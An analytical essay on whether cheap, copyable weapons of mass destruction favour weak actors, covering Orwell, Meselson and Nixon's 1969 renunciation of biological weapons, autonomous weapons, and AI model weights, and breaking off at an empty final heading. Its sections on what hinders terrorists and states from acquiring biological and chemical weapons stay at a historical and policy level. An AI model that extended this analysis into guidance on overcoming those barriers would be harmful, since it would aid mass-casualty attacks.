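# Cheap weapons of mass destruction, copied AI models, and whether cheapness favours attack or defence

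## The argument that cheap weapons favour the weak

Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and, by extension, any weapon that can kill very large numbers of people at once. According to a long-standing argument, when such a weapon becomes cheap and easy to copy, power shifts towards weaker actors, meaning poor states, armed groups or individuals with far fewer resources than the state they oppose. Strong states lose a monopoly and gain little, because they could already do as much damage by more expensive means. The usual example is the biological weapon, called "the poor man's atomic bomb" because, as the law and national security publication Lawfare explains, countries too poor for a nuclear programme could still manage a biological one. In the 2020s, writers on artificial intelligence applied the same reasoning to AI models, which are expensive to train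 but very cheap to copy.

People who rely on the argument seldom write out the whole of it. Written out, it has seven steps:

1. The price of mass destruction falls.
2. Others can copy the means, by theft, by purchase or by working out the same thing for themselves.
3. The damage from a single attack stays large.
4. More actors with a motive to attack can therefore afford to.
5. Defence costs more than attack, or arrives later.
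6. Threats of retaliation do not stop everyone.
7. So the strongest states lose most.

The price figures are weak evidence. A 1969 United Nations study put the cost of causing one civilian casualty per square kilometre at about $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear, $600 with chemical and $1 with biological. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz repeats these numbers in *Pathogens as Weapons* (2003) but warns that the method behind them is unknown, so they are better evidence of what officials believed than of actual costs. As an extreme case of easy copying, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines a nuclear bomb that anyone could build from glass, metal and a battery. He argues that no government could keep such a discovery secret for long.

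The third step in the argument is that a single weapon can kill a great many people. Without this step, cheapness and copying would matter little, since kitchen knives are cheap and anybody can get one, but they don't threaten governments. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a report for the US Congress, a single missile or aircraft with a weapon of mass destruction can kill as many people as thousands of planeloads of conventional arms.

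The fourth step counts only actors with a motive, who are far fewer than those who could pay. Koblentz thinks biological weapons appeal mainly to dissatisfied states and a limited number of terrorist groups, and that most states are content enough with their position not to seek them. On defence, he says that a new vaccine typically takes eight to ten years, while turning a pathogen into a weapon takes two or three. Retaliation requires knowing who attacked, and *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, argues that genetically engineered weapons would undermine deterrence partly because victims would struggle to identify their attacker.

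A falling price hurts the strong only if the high price was protecting them. The conclusion also needs this premise, but the list leaves it out. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, the biologist Matthew Meselson recalled advising the US government, and he made this point the centre of his case against "a super cheap strategic weapon". A country can become protected or exposed without any change in the weapon. During the Cold War the United States and its allies faced stronger conventional forces in Europe and relied on nuclear weapons to make up the difference. The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States as the largest conventional power. According to remarks published by MIT News in 1992, nuclear weapons were still the great equaliser, but the United States had become "the equalizee".

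"Lose most" is also ambiguous. If it refers to lives, the claim is doubtful even on the evidence of people worried about the spread of these weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1993 that the states then seeking them endangered their own neighbours more than anyone else. In its account, the United States stood to lose freedom of action, because it would have to reconsider which allies and interests were worth the risk of a nuclear attack. The argument is easier to defend if "lose most" refers to that kind of loss.

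### Orwell's rule

George Orwell made an early general statement of the idea in *You and the Atom Bomb*, which the British weekly *Tribune* printed on 19 October 1945, about ten weeks after Hiroshima. He complained that the newspapers were full of diagrams of protons while hardly anyone asked the question he thought mattered most: "How difficult are these things to manufacture?"

He asked because he saw a rule in history. He wrote that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, but that when the weapon is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance". He classed tanks, battleships and bombing planes as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. A simple weapon, he wrote, "gives claws to the weak", provided nobody has found an answer to it. That condition is an early form of the fifth step of the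 modern argument.

Orwell's main example is the musket, which for a period after the invention of the flintlock was fairly efficient but simple enough to make almost anywhere. He thinks this combination made the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle that followed was more complicated, but scores of countries could make it, it was easy to smuggle, and it used little ammunition. Peoples who could not make rifles could still buy them, so Boers, Bulgars, Abyssinians, Moroccans and even Tibetans were able to fight for their independence.

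This is thin evidence. Orwell allows that there are exceptions but does not look for any, and he claims only that the rifle let these peoples put up a fight, "sometimes with success". The Boers, first on his list, lost their war with Britain in 1902. Orwell describes a tendency and gives some examples, and later writers have adopted the argument in much the same form.

Orwell had gathered that the atomic bomb was enormously expensive and that only three or four countries could build it. He therefore expected two or three super-states to arm themselves, tacitly agree never to use the bomb on one another, and rule everybody else without much fear of revolt. If the bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, he thought, it might have plunged the world back into barbarism, or it might have ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state, but he did not say which was more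 likely.

### Weak against strong, attack against defence

The claim that cheap weapons help the weak is different from the claim that they help attackers. The first is about whether the side with few resources gains or the side with many, and the second is about whether attack or defence gets easier. Most of Orwell's riflemen were weak and were defending their own country, while a group that releases a pathogen in a capital city is weak and attacking. The two claims are easy to confuse in discussions of biological terrorism, where the weak party is nearly always the attacker.

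Scholars of war use the term "offence-defence balance" for the relative ease of carrying out an attack and of defending against it. The first scholars to use the concept applied it to capturing territory by defeating an army. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, apply it more widely, and insist that a balance exists only relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. On this view, it makes sense to ask whether drones favour attack only if one specifies whose drones they are and what they are attacking.

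Suppose a poor state with a large and hostile neighbour acquires a handful of cheap weapons that can destroy the neighbour's cities, announces that it has them, and the neighbour cannot stop them. The weak state has plainly gained. The balance has moved towards offence in attacks on cities, which are now easier, but towards defence in invasions, because an invader now risks losing its own cities. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a similar argument from the political scientist Erik Gartzke, that an advantage for attackers in cyberspace can support defence in the physical world.

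Cheap weapons can also make attack easier while leaving the weak worse off. A rich state might buy them by the hundred thousand and overrun a neighbour that can afford only a few hundred.

Real cases are less clear than the invented one. Iraq said in 1995 that it had built its chemical and biological weapons as a deterrent. Koblentz reports that United Nations inspectors also found evidence of plans for surprise attacks, and observes that states have an incentive to describe such programmes as defensive. He also doubts that biological weapons make good deterrents. They depend on surprise, and an enemy with accurate intelligence about them can organise medical measures in advance. A state therefore has to keep the weapons secret to keep them useful, and that secrecy weakens the threat. If he is right, the poor state in the example would do better with a small nuclear arsenal than with a biological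 one, but nuclear arsenals, unlike biological ones, are not cheap.

### Three kinds of weapon

The label "weapon of mass destruction" covers weapons that differ in almost every respect that matters to the argument. A nuclear weapon draws its energy from the nuclei of atoms and kills by blast, heat and radiation. A chemical weapon is a poison. A biological weapon uses a living organism that causes disease, or a toxin that an organism produces. The comparison below follows the Office of Technology Assessment, and the last row also draws on Koblentz. The costs are estimates from 1993.

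| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material bottleneck | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the greatest single obstacle for most countries | Weaker: most of the equipment has civilian uses | Weakest: virtually all of the equipment has civilian uses |
| Cost | About $200 million for the cheapest open route to one bomb a year; 10 to 50 times as much for a larger secret programme | Tens of millions of dollars for a substantial arsenal | Possibly under $10 million for a large arsenal |
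| Predictability | Highest of the three | Varies with weather and terrain | Varies with weather and from person to person; full effect takes days or weeks |
| Ability to spread | Fallout drifts but does not multiply | Vapour drifts but does not multiply | Multiplies inside its victims; some diseases pass between people |

Nuclear weapons fit Orwell's category of the expensive weapon well. They require a scarce material, which states have guarded with some success for half a century. Neither of the other columns includes a comparable material that states could guard.

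How much a weapon's predictability matters depends on who is attacking. An army wants to know what a weapon will do, when, and to whom, and a change of wind can carry a biological agent back over the troops who released it. An attacker who only wants to kill many people has less reason to care. The unreliability of biological weapons may therefore deter states more than it deters the small groups that the argument is about.

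"Ability to spread" can mean two things. In a 2009 Rorotoko essay on his book *Living Weapons*, Koblentz stresses that pathogens reproduce inside a host, so a small quantity can infect many people. This is true even of anthrax, which does not normally pass from person to person. Smallpox and plague are also contagious, so the harm can grow after the attack is over and the disease can reach the attacker's own side.

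Weight for weight, chemical weapons kill far fewer people than nuclear or biological weapons, and the Office of Technology Assessment questioned whether they should count as weapons of mass destruction at all. Yet armies have used them more than the other two, heavily in the First World War and again in the 1980s, when Iraq's use of them against Iran caused some 50,000 Iranian casualties. Biological weapons are the cheapest of the three but have played no prominent part in any war, so price alone does not determine which weapons people use.

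### Model weights

The AI model behind a chatbot consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers start with roughly random numbers, have the model predict pieces of text, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times on expensive hardware. The finished weights are stored in files, like any other data. Anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model without paying to train it again. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models.

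The step about copying applies better to model weights than to any weapon, since a copied file is exact and needs no factory. Daniel Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, lists the ways an actor might get a comparable capability even when a developer withholds its model: theft, leaks, independent development, access bought through intermediaries, a rival's release, or distillation, which means training another model on the first one's outputs. He also sees a special drawback to publishing weights, because nobody can recall a copy.

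Other papers apply different steps of the argument. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on advanced AI, addresses price and the number of possible attackers. It argues that the cost of each additional attempt at sophisticated hacking is falling fast, and that fairly unskilled people can now rent a model to do what once took a team of experienced operators. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) is closer to the conclusion about the strong. It argues that the United States has invested in aircraft carriers and advanced fighters, and that an opponent who adds small, specialised models to swarms of inexpensive drones could make those forces ruinously costly to defend without ever matching them. Such weapons would depend little on the giant models that attract most attention.

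The argument fits copied AI models least well at the step about damage. Unlike a bomb or a pathogen, a model's weights do no harm by themselves, and how much harm they make possible depends on the task and on what else the user has. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) accepts that AI is lowering the resources needed to create potent threats, but finds no sign, as of November 2025, that AI lets individuals or small groups seriously threaten a society's survival.

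Weights also differ from a pathogen because the same file can help the people under attack. Commey separates sophisticated adversaries, who may find a substitute for a withheld model anyway, from opportunistic ones, who mostly cannot and so gain nearly the full capability when a developer publishes it. He adds that many defenders are also short of money and have no other way to get the model. A volunteer who maintains widely used software, for example, is a weak actor. Cheap copies reach that volunteer as well as the people trying to break in, and we can't tell from Orwell's rule which of them will benefit more.

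## Why the United States gave up biological weapons

In the summer of 1963 Matthew Meselson, a young Harvard biologist, took a temporary job at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. His superiors wanted him to study nuclear weapons in Europe, but he told them he knew nothing about the subject and asked to study chemical and biological weapons instead. The work took him to Fort Detrick in Maryland, the army's biological warfare laboratory. Meselson told Statecraft some sixty years later that a colonel giving him a tour there showed him a building about seven storeys high, with false windows, and said it was for making anthrax spores. When Meselson asked why the army wanted them, he was told they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons as a strategic weapon, meaning one for striking an enemy's homeland rather than its troops in the field.

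The colonel presented the weapon's low price as an advantage, but Meselson saw it as a disadvantage for the United States. He was appalled by the idea of hydrogen bombs that cost a dollar each. He reasoned that the country was best off if strategic weapons stayed so expensive that nobody else could afford them, and next best off if only its friends could.

Meselson calls this argument irrefutable, but it holds only if the cheap weapon gives poor states something they lack and gives the rich state nothing it values. If the rich state has a real use for the weapon, it must weigh that use against the danger of others getting it too, and it can't decide from the price alone.

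### The argument as he made it in 1969

Meselson was 94 when he gave the interview, and some of his memories are wrong. He places the debate over anti-ballistic missiles under President Reagan, although it was under way in 1969. He also doubts that the armed forces ever formally adopted a biological weapon. But *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes a substantial arsenal of two lethal bacteria, three agents meant to incapacitate and two crop diseases, which the army replenished every year because the stocks did not keep.

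A much earlier record is Meselson's testimony to senators behind closed doors on 30 April 1969. The transcript was published that June, with the secrets removed, in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969). It confirms the 1963 visit to Fort Detrick and includes the argument about price, though much more briefly than the interview does. In his written statement, Meselson listed reasons for treating chemical and biological weapons differently from ordinary ones. One was that, once developed, they could be "exceedingly cheap", fairly easy to produce and quick to spread. He told the senators that such weapons held advantages for poor and small countries without nuclear arms, but none for nuclear powers. Meselson's *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, an edited version that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed in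 January 1970, adds that this is especially true of biological weapons.

The words "once developed" are important. Senator Stuart Symington supposed that any country with a grudge could start killing Americans with very little effort. Meselson told him that this common impression was mistaken. He said that a biological weapon with a predictable effect took sophisticated work, and he doubted that even Switzerland or Israel could make a reliable one without a large programme of research and testing.

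In the same written statement he explained how the weapon might become cheap for small states. Inventing a weapon takes far more skill and effort than reproducing an existing one. The weapons small powers could get would therefore depend on what the great powers developed first and how long they kept the results secret. By this argument, the American programme was making the weapon cheaper for everyone else. This argument, which also applies to AI models, is better than the one about dollar hydrogen bombs because it explains how stopping work in Maryland could affect what a poor country was able to do.

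Meselson spent more time on the other claim, that germs were no use to a nuclear power. He reasoned roughly that anthrax takes days to make people ill and does no damage to missiles, so a nuclear state under attack could still retaliate with its whole arsenal. He also argued that nobody could predict whether an anthrax warhead would be highly lethal across thousands of square miles or kill no one, and that the agent's low weight was no great advantage because most of the weight was in the missile.

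The committee's chairman, William Fulbright, wondered whether biological weapons might still be worth having for retaliation, in addition to nuclear weapons. Meselson called them "ridiculous" as strategic weapons and thought they would add nothing useful. He argued that a country that advertised them would in effect be announcing a plan to wipe out populations, and would lose any chance of an understanding to limit the damage once a war had begun. He conceded that smaller attacks, well below the level of nuclear war, were more realistic.

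### From the airport to the White House

Meselson had been making his case inside the government since 1963, at first with little effect. He recalls that interest grew when West Germany's defence minister asked for authority to use the American chemical weapons stored in his country, a request that went straight to the most senior officials in Washington. Outside government, Meselson encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing biological warfare, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012).

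Then Richard Nixon won the presidency and chose Henry Kissinger, a friend of Meselson's from Harvard, as his national security adviser. Kissinger and Meselson ran into each other on a ramp at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about Meselson's subject, and Meselson offered to write him some papers. The Nixon Foundation tells the same story, but its account may well have come from Meselson, so it is weak confirmation.

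The declassified papers summarised in *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, give a less personal account. In a memorandum filed under April 1969, Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for an immediate review of the chemical and biological programmes. Kissinger recommended a study to Nixon, and the order for it went out on 28 May, according to the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*. Laird later wrote by hand to remind a subordinate that he had requested the study himself. His department was late with its contribution. Meanwhile, the American ambassador to the United Nations warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the government had no settled position. Britain had already proposed a treaty against germ weapons, and the Soviet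 Union had its own proposals before the General Assembly.

On 30 October senior officials met at the White House to discuss a paper that raised eleven issues. According to the minutes, the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), Kissinger sorted these into three groups: biological weapons, chemical weapons, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a treaty against using either in war that the United States had signed but never ratified. Laird had been complaining for months that people lumped biological and chemical weapons together. Once officials had separated them, the government could give up biological weapons and keep chemical ones.

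Within a month, on 25 November, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all biological weapons and confine its research to defence. Kissinger passed the decision on to the departments in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, along with the president's support for the British draft treaty. The argument about price does not appear in the State Department's summaries of these papers, but they run to only a few lines each, so someone may still have used it.

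### Why Nixon agreed

In his public statement, Nixon said the United States was giving up biological weapons because their consequences were unpredictable and possibly uncontrollable, and because they might cause global epidemics. He did not mention that they were cheap. He had an obvious motive for leaving this out, since saying it would have advertised the weapons to poor countries. Meselson has always thought it best to say as little as possible about the subject in public.

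Doubts about the weapons' military value were widespread, although the programme was not a technical failure. *Biological warfare*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes that Nixon closed it just when 25 years of effort had brought it to fruition. Tucker and Mahan explain that, under American doctrine, the lethal agents existed to deter a biological attack and to retaliate if one came. Nuclear weapons could do both. William Safire, Nixon's speechwriter, recalled asking about deterrence and being told, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Meselson adds that Fort Detrick could hardly get the armed services to take its products, because commanders wanted to know how many aircraft a mission would need and usually nobody could tell them.

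The war in Vietnam put pressure on the government too. American forces were using tear gas there in large quantities, sometimes just before bombing raids, and most other countries that had considered the question thought the Geneva Protocol forbade this. At home, nerve gas from an army test in Utah had killed about 6,000 sheep in March 1968. Renouncing biological weapons allowed Nixon to show restraint without giving up anything his troops were using.

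The strongest evidence that politics influenced the decision comes from Meselson. Nixon's announcement had left open whether it covered toxins, because chemists as well as living organisms can make some of them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep toxins, and Kissinger favoured a compromise that would have allowed synthetic ones. Meselson wrote a mostly technical paper against toxins, with a section on the president's authority and credibility built around a question in a newspaper editorial about how Nixon could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. In February 1970 Nixon gave up toxins, however they were made. According to Meselson, Kissinger told him afterwards that only the section on credibility had mattered to the president. Meselson probably didn't invent this, since it implies that his technical arguments had no effect on Nixon.

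Cheapness alone probably doesn't explain why the United States gave up biological weapons, because it kept nerve gas, which was also cheap. Meselson testified in 1969 that a considerable number of smaller nations could equip their forces with nerve gas "without great economic strain". Yet Nixon renounced only its first use and kept a stockpile for retaliation, which his successors did not finish destroying until 2023. Soldiers could see a use for nerve gas on a battlefield, as they could not for germs, and even Meselson told the senators that a limited capability in Europe might be desirable. The comparison is imperfect, because germs were cheaper still and potentially far more destructive. Meselson's argument probably helped to persuade people who were already close to agreeing, but I see little sign that it could have brought about the decision alone.

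### The treaty and the Soviet programme

The British had circulated their proposal in August 1968, and the Senate committee printed it with Meselson's testimony. The Geneva Protocol banned only the use of germs in war, while the British proposal would also have banned their production. The British admitted that nobody could verify such a ban. The organisms had medical and veterinary uses, and a country could grow them quickly, cheaply and without special facilities. Their low cost was a reason to want a ban, but it also made a ban hard to police. Instead of inspections, the British suggested that a body of experts might investigate complaints.

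The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the declassified papers says that Nixon's announcement was meant to help win Senate approval for the Convention and the Geneva Protocol. The Senate approved neither during his first term, and the Convention came into force only in 1975.

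By then the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty, was breaking it on a huge scale. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) how Soviet leaders expanded their secret programme in the 1970s behind a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, and how the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson had earlier found that explanation plausible, but he led the team that disproved it in a 1994 paper in *Science*.

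This is awkward for his argument, because the Soviet Union, as the other nuclear superpower, had as much reason as the United States to keep strategic weapons expensive, yet its leaders evidently believed that biological weapons were worth having. Suspicion may explain part of this. Ken Alibek, a senior manager at Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. If suspicion did play a part, the United States failed to persuade the government best placed to follow its example.

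The argument still stands, because it is about what a rich state ought to want, and states can misjudge their interests. Soviet secrecy also limited the harm to the American aim. In 1969 Meselson feared that great powers would make biological weapons respectable and leave an easy path for others to follow. A programme that Moscow denied having did less of both than an open one would have. The danger returned when the Soviet Union broke up and its weapons scientists needed work.

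Meselson still defends treaties without inspectors, for a reason he heard from a Soviet diplomat who negotiated on chemical weapons. The diplomat told him that governments usually decide on weapons programmes in committee, so when the soldiers propose a secret one, somebody from the foreign ministry can ask what happens if the other side finds out. If anyone in Moscow asked that question in the 1970s, it did not stop the Soviet Union from pursuing a secret biological weapons programme.

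### Which states want them

Biological weapons are cheap, but few states have built arsenals of them. Japan used germs in China during the Second World War, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq all filled weapons with them, but even lists that include suspected programmes contain only a couple of dozen states. Far more countries than that have had the laboratories and the money to make them.

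The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang examined the pattern statistically in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2014). They assembled data on which countries had pursued or possessed chemical and biological weapons in the decades after 1945, and combined them with existing data on nuclear programmes. They then estimated how pursuing or possessing one kind of weapon changed the likelihood that a country would seek another, allowing for other influences such as its wealth and the threats it faced.

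Horowitz and Narang found that states that pursued one kind of weapon of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical or biological) tended to pursue the others as well. At that stage, states treated the weapons more as a set than as substitutes, which counts against the idea behind the nickname, that poor states choose germs instead of the bomb. But they also found that states that had acquired nuclear weapons became less likely to pursue or keep chemical and biological ones. That second finding fits the nickname better, and it fits Meselson's testimony that biological weapons are of little use to a nuclear power.

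The study covers few cases, and some of its data must be wrong because governments hide these programmes. Fear may also lead a government to seek every kind of weapon at once, which would explain the association without one weapon leading to another. The Soviet Union is a clear exception to the second result. Still, the study gives some support to the idea that demand matters more than price.

Meselson now puts this more strongly. He says the decision to have biological weapons is the rate-limiting step, a biologist's term for the slow step that sets the pace of a chain of reactions. After that, he told Statecraft, making some is not very difficult, though making sophisticated ones may be. This seems to conflict with his warning to Symington about Switzerland and Israel, but the two statements are compatible if "some" weapons means crude and unreliable ones. Former programmes can help to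 show how hard reliable ones are to make. He also thinks that predicting what will enter a leader's mind is almost hopeless, so his practical advice is to keep the incentive low and avoid giving anyone the idea.

### The same case against autonomous weapons

In the 2010s several AI researchers made a similar argument against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, argued in a 2015 open letter that such weapons need no costly or scarce raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply. It warned that they would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market, and called them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Tegmark himself has drawn the parallel with Meselson, and his institute gave Meselson an award in 2019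 for his part in the ban on biological weapons.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also signed the letter, gives another reason to count these devices as weapons of mass destruction. A million rifles kill very few people unless a million soldiers carry them, and an army of that size needs a state to support it. If each weapon finds its own target, a small group could launch as many as it could buy, and the number of deaths would depend on money instead of manpower. Russell concludes that the great powers would be foolish to develop weapons that so many others would acquire.

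This matches Meselson's first claim, that weaker actors would gain. His second claim is much harder to apply to autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, argues in *Army of None* (2018) that the success of a weapons ban depends on how horrible people think the weapon is, how useful armies think it is, and how many countries have to cooperate. Biological weapons were seen as very horrible and not very useful. Autonomous weapons have none of the military defects that Meselson described to the Senate. They act at once, can destroy equipment as well as people, and do not spread disease to the side that launched them. Those that need no radio link to an operator can also keep working when the enemy jams radio signals.

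A great power that gave up autonomous weapons would therefore be giving up something it wanted, as the United States would have been if it had given up nerve gas in 1969. Supporters of a ban have tried to reduce that sacrifice by proposing to ban only small anti-personnel weapons, which are the most suited to mass killing. That would work best if armies had little use for these weapons, but in Ukraine both sides have sent great numbers of small explosive drones after individual soldiers. Human pilots control most of them, but jamming gives both sides a reason to let the drones finish the attack by themselves.

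## What it takes to acquire a biological or chemical weapon

Meselson told the Senate in 1969 that biological weapons could be very cheap once somebody had developed them. In support, writers most often quote figures from the same year, ranging from $2,000 per square kilometre for conventional weapons to $1 for biological ones, and usually credit them to the United Nations. The UN did publish a study of chemical and biological weapons that summer, but its experts thought a serious arsenal would be expensive.

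### One dollar per square kilometre

In his foreword to the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969), Secretary-General U Thant repeated his earlier statement that countries could make these weapons "quite cheaply, quickly and secretly". But the fourteen experts he had asked to write the report, who came from both sides of the Cold War, said in their chapter on economics that a sophisticated arsenal would be very costly, and that a country would have to pay for it on top of its conventional weapons, since no army could rely on gas or germs alone. They estimated that one plant complex for nerve-gas munitions would cost about $150 million, and pointed out that a squadron of modern bombers costs far more than the bombs it carries. They did accept that any developing country could get a limited capability somehow, and that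 the expense might not seem excessive compared with a nuclear programme.

Nothing in their discussion of production, delivery or protection resembles the $1 figure. They did compare the three kinds of weapon by the investment each would need over several years. *'Horrors Beyond Control Of Mankind'* (1969), a New Zealand Press Association report sent from New York the day after the study came out, gives roughly $5 billion to $10 billion for a nuclear weapon and $1 billion to $5 billion for either a chemical or a biological one. On those numbers, a biological weapon costs between a tenth as much as a nuclear weapon and just as much, and is no cheaper than nerve gas, whereas in the famous comparison germs are 800 times cheaper than nuclear weapons and 600 times cheaper than nerve gas.

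The famous figures seem to have reached many later writers through *America the Vulnerable* (1987), a book by Joseph Douglass and Neil Livingstone, who attributed them to experts appearing before a UN panel in 1969. The figures can't be traced further back. This may be how people came to mistake an estimate by unnamed experts for a finding of the UN study. The unit is also uncertain, because some writers take $1 as the price of attacking a square kilometre and others as the price of causing one casualty within it.

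Whatever the experts had in mind, $1 can hardly cover more than the material used up in an attack. It leaves out research, testing, storage, aircraft and staff, and it assumes that the weapon works. Suppose a programme costs F to set up and then makes n attacks, each of which costs c and works with probability p. The average cost of an attack that works is then:

(F + n × c) ÷ (n × p)

In an invented example, a weapons programme costs $10 million to set up and $10,000 per attack, and each attack has a one in ten chance of working. A group that attacks once spends about $100 million per expected success. A state that prepares a thousand attacks spends $200,000 per expected success, which is 500 times less. The state's figure is lower because it spreads the setup cost over many weapons, which a small group usually cannot do. This counts against the idea that cheap germs favour the weak, although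 a group that needs only one success and accepts long odds may try anyway.

### Three attempts

Real programmes give a better idea of the cost than the 1969 figures do, though governments and sects do not publish accounts. The largest was run by the Soviet Union, which expanded it in secret after signing the treaty banning such programmes. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), a paper on how much it is worth spending to prevent biological catastrophes, dates the Soviet programme from 1920 to 1992. By the paper's dates, each of the eight state programmes that began in 1945 or later lasted at least twelve years, though governments may not have needed that long.

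A Japanese religious sect and, probably, a single American scientist are at the other end of the scale. Philipp Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes the sect's biological programme as the most extensive then known by any non-state group. He counts it and the anthrax letters of 2001 as the only two known non-state efforts of their kind. The money and staff figures below are rough, and the Soviet budget is an estimate by Ken Alibek, the former Biopreparat manager.

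| | Soviet programme | Aum Shinrikyo | Anthrax letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Around $1 billion a year near the end | Often put at around $30 million for nerve gas; less certain for germs | None of its own |
| Staff | Tens of thousands | A small inner circle of a large sect | One, according to the FBI |
| Duration | 1920 to 1992 | About 1990 to 1995 | Probably weeks or months, after some 20 years of professional experience |
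| Known deaths | At least 66, in the Sverdlovsk accident | None from germs; 21 from nerve gas | 5 |

The Aum Shinrikyo sect expected the end of the world and tried to bring it about. It had plenty of money, recruited science graduates and owned premises where the police left it alone for years. Its several attempts to spread disease killed nobody, as far as anyone knows. Bleek concludes that these failures did not discourage it. The authorities had not recognised the attempts as attacks, so the sect lost little besides money.

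The sect's nerve gas attack in Matsumoto in 1994 eventually killed eight people, and on 20 March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo underground. Jean Pascal Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the Tokyo toll at thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured. If the sect spent $30 million on nerve gas, each death cost it over a million dollars. Including the injured, many of whom were only lightly hurt, lowers the figure to about $5,000 per casualty, still several times the $600 that the famous comparison gives for nerve gas.

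Germs are by far the cheaper choice in the 1969 comparison, yet Aum Shinrikyo, the one group that seriously tried both, killed people only with gas. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) studies how the sect went about it. The research was based on long interviews with key members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that when Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, presented the study, he said a trained person could more or less follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, but that for germs "you need to have a hands-on feel". Aum is only one sect, and a better-run one might have done better with germs, but it is the closest thing there is to a direct comparison.

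The anthrax letters sent to journalists and senators in the autumn of 2001 killed five people and made seventeen others ill. In 2010 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent them on his own. Ivins was a microbiologist at the army's laboratories at Fort Detrick, where the colonel had told Meselson about cheap weapons in 1963. He had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attack cost almost nothing only because the US government had already paid for what made it possible, including Ivins's two decades of experience.

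So the cheapest of the three attempts killed more people than Aum's biological programme, which had far more money but no comparable expert. We can learn little from the cost of an attempt without also knowing who made it.

### Skill that written instructions leave out

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) uses it to explain why developing biological weapons has been slow and expensive and has rarely produced what sponsors expected, however much they spent. She argues that living organisms vary, so written instructions never cover everything that can go wrong, and people learn to cope by working beside others who already can. A programme's success therefore depends on how well its managers let people share what they know, and money cannot quickly make up for bad management.

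Secrecy makes this worse. In an earlier article with the same title, Ouagrham-Gormley argued that hidden programmes have to restrict the exchange of knowledge they most need, which keeps their staff from learning from each other. She found the same kinds of organisational problems in South Africa's small programme and in Aum Shinrikyo as in the large state programmes. If she is right, secrecy greatly hinders the actors the cheap-weapons argument is about, since a terrorist group has to hide from everybody, including the state it operates in.

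Kathleen Vogel, who studies how science works in practice, reached a similar view in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). In 2002 a laboratory in New York State announced that it had made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, and many commentators took this as proof that anyone would soon be able to do the same. Vogel talked to the scientists and found that their success had depended on skills built up over years in that laboratory, and that other trained people had trouble reproducing the work from the published account.

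This bears on the second step of the cheap-weapons argument, that others can copy the means. Meselson assumed that reproducing a weapon takes far less skill than inventing it, which is surely true to some extent. But Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel give reasons to think that copying a biological weapon is also hard, and that the most useful thing to acquire is often a person with the right skills.

ISSF's *Roundtable 9-3* praises the book's interviews with veterans of the Soviet and American programmes. The interviews are hard to match, but veterans may overrate their own craft. A more serious problem is that failures have several causes. Aum's leaders were erratic as well as inexperienced, and with so few cases nobody can say how much each fault contributed. The big state programmes also had to satisfy generals, who wanted a weapon that would store well and behave predictably, and the Soviet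 Union did get weapons it was prepared to deploy. A group content with one crude attack has a lower standard to meet, so the record of state programmes may exaggerate the difficulties it would face.

### Buying the skill instead

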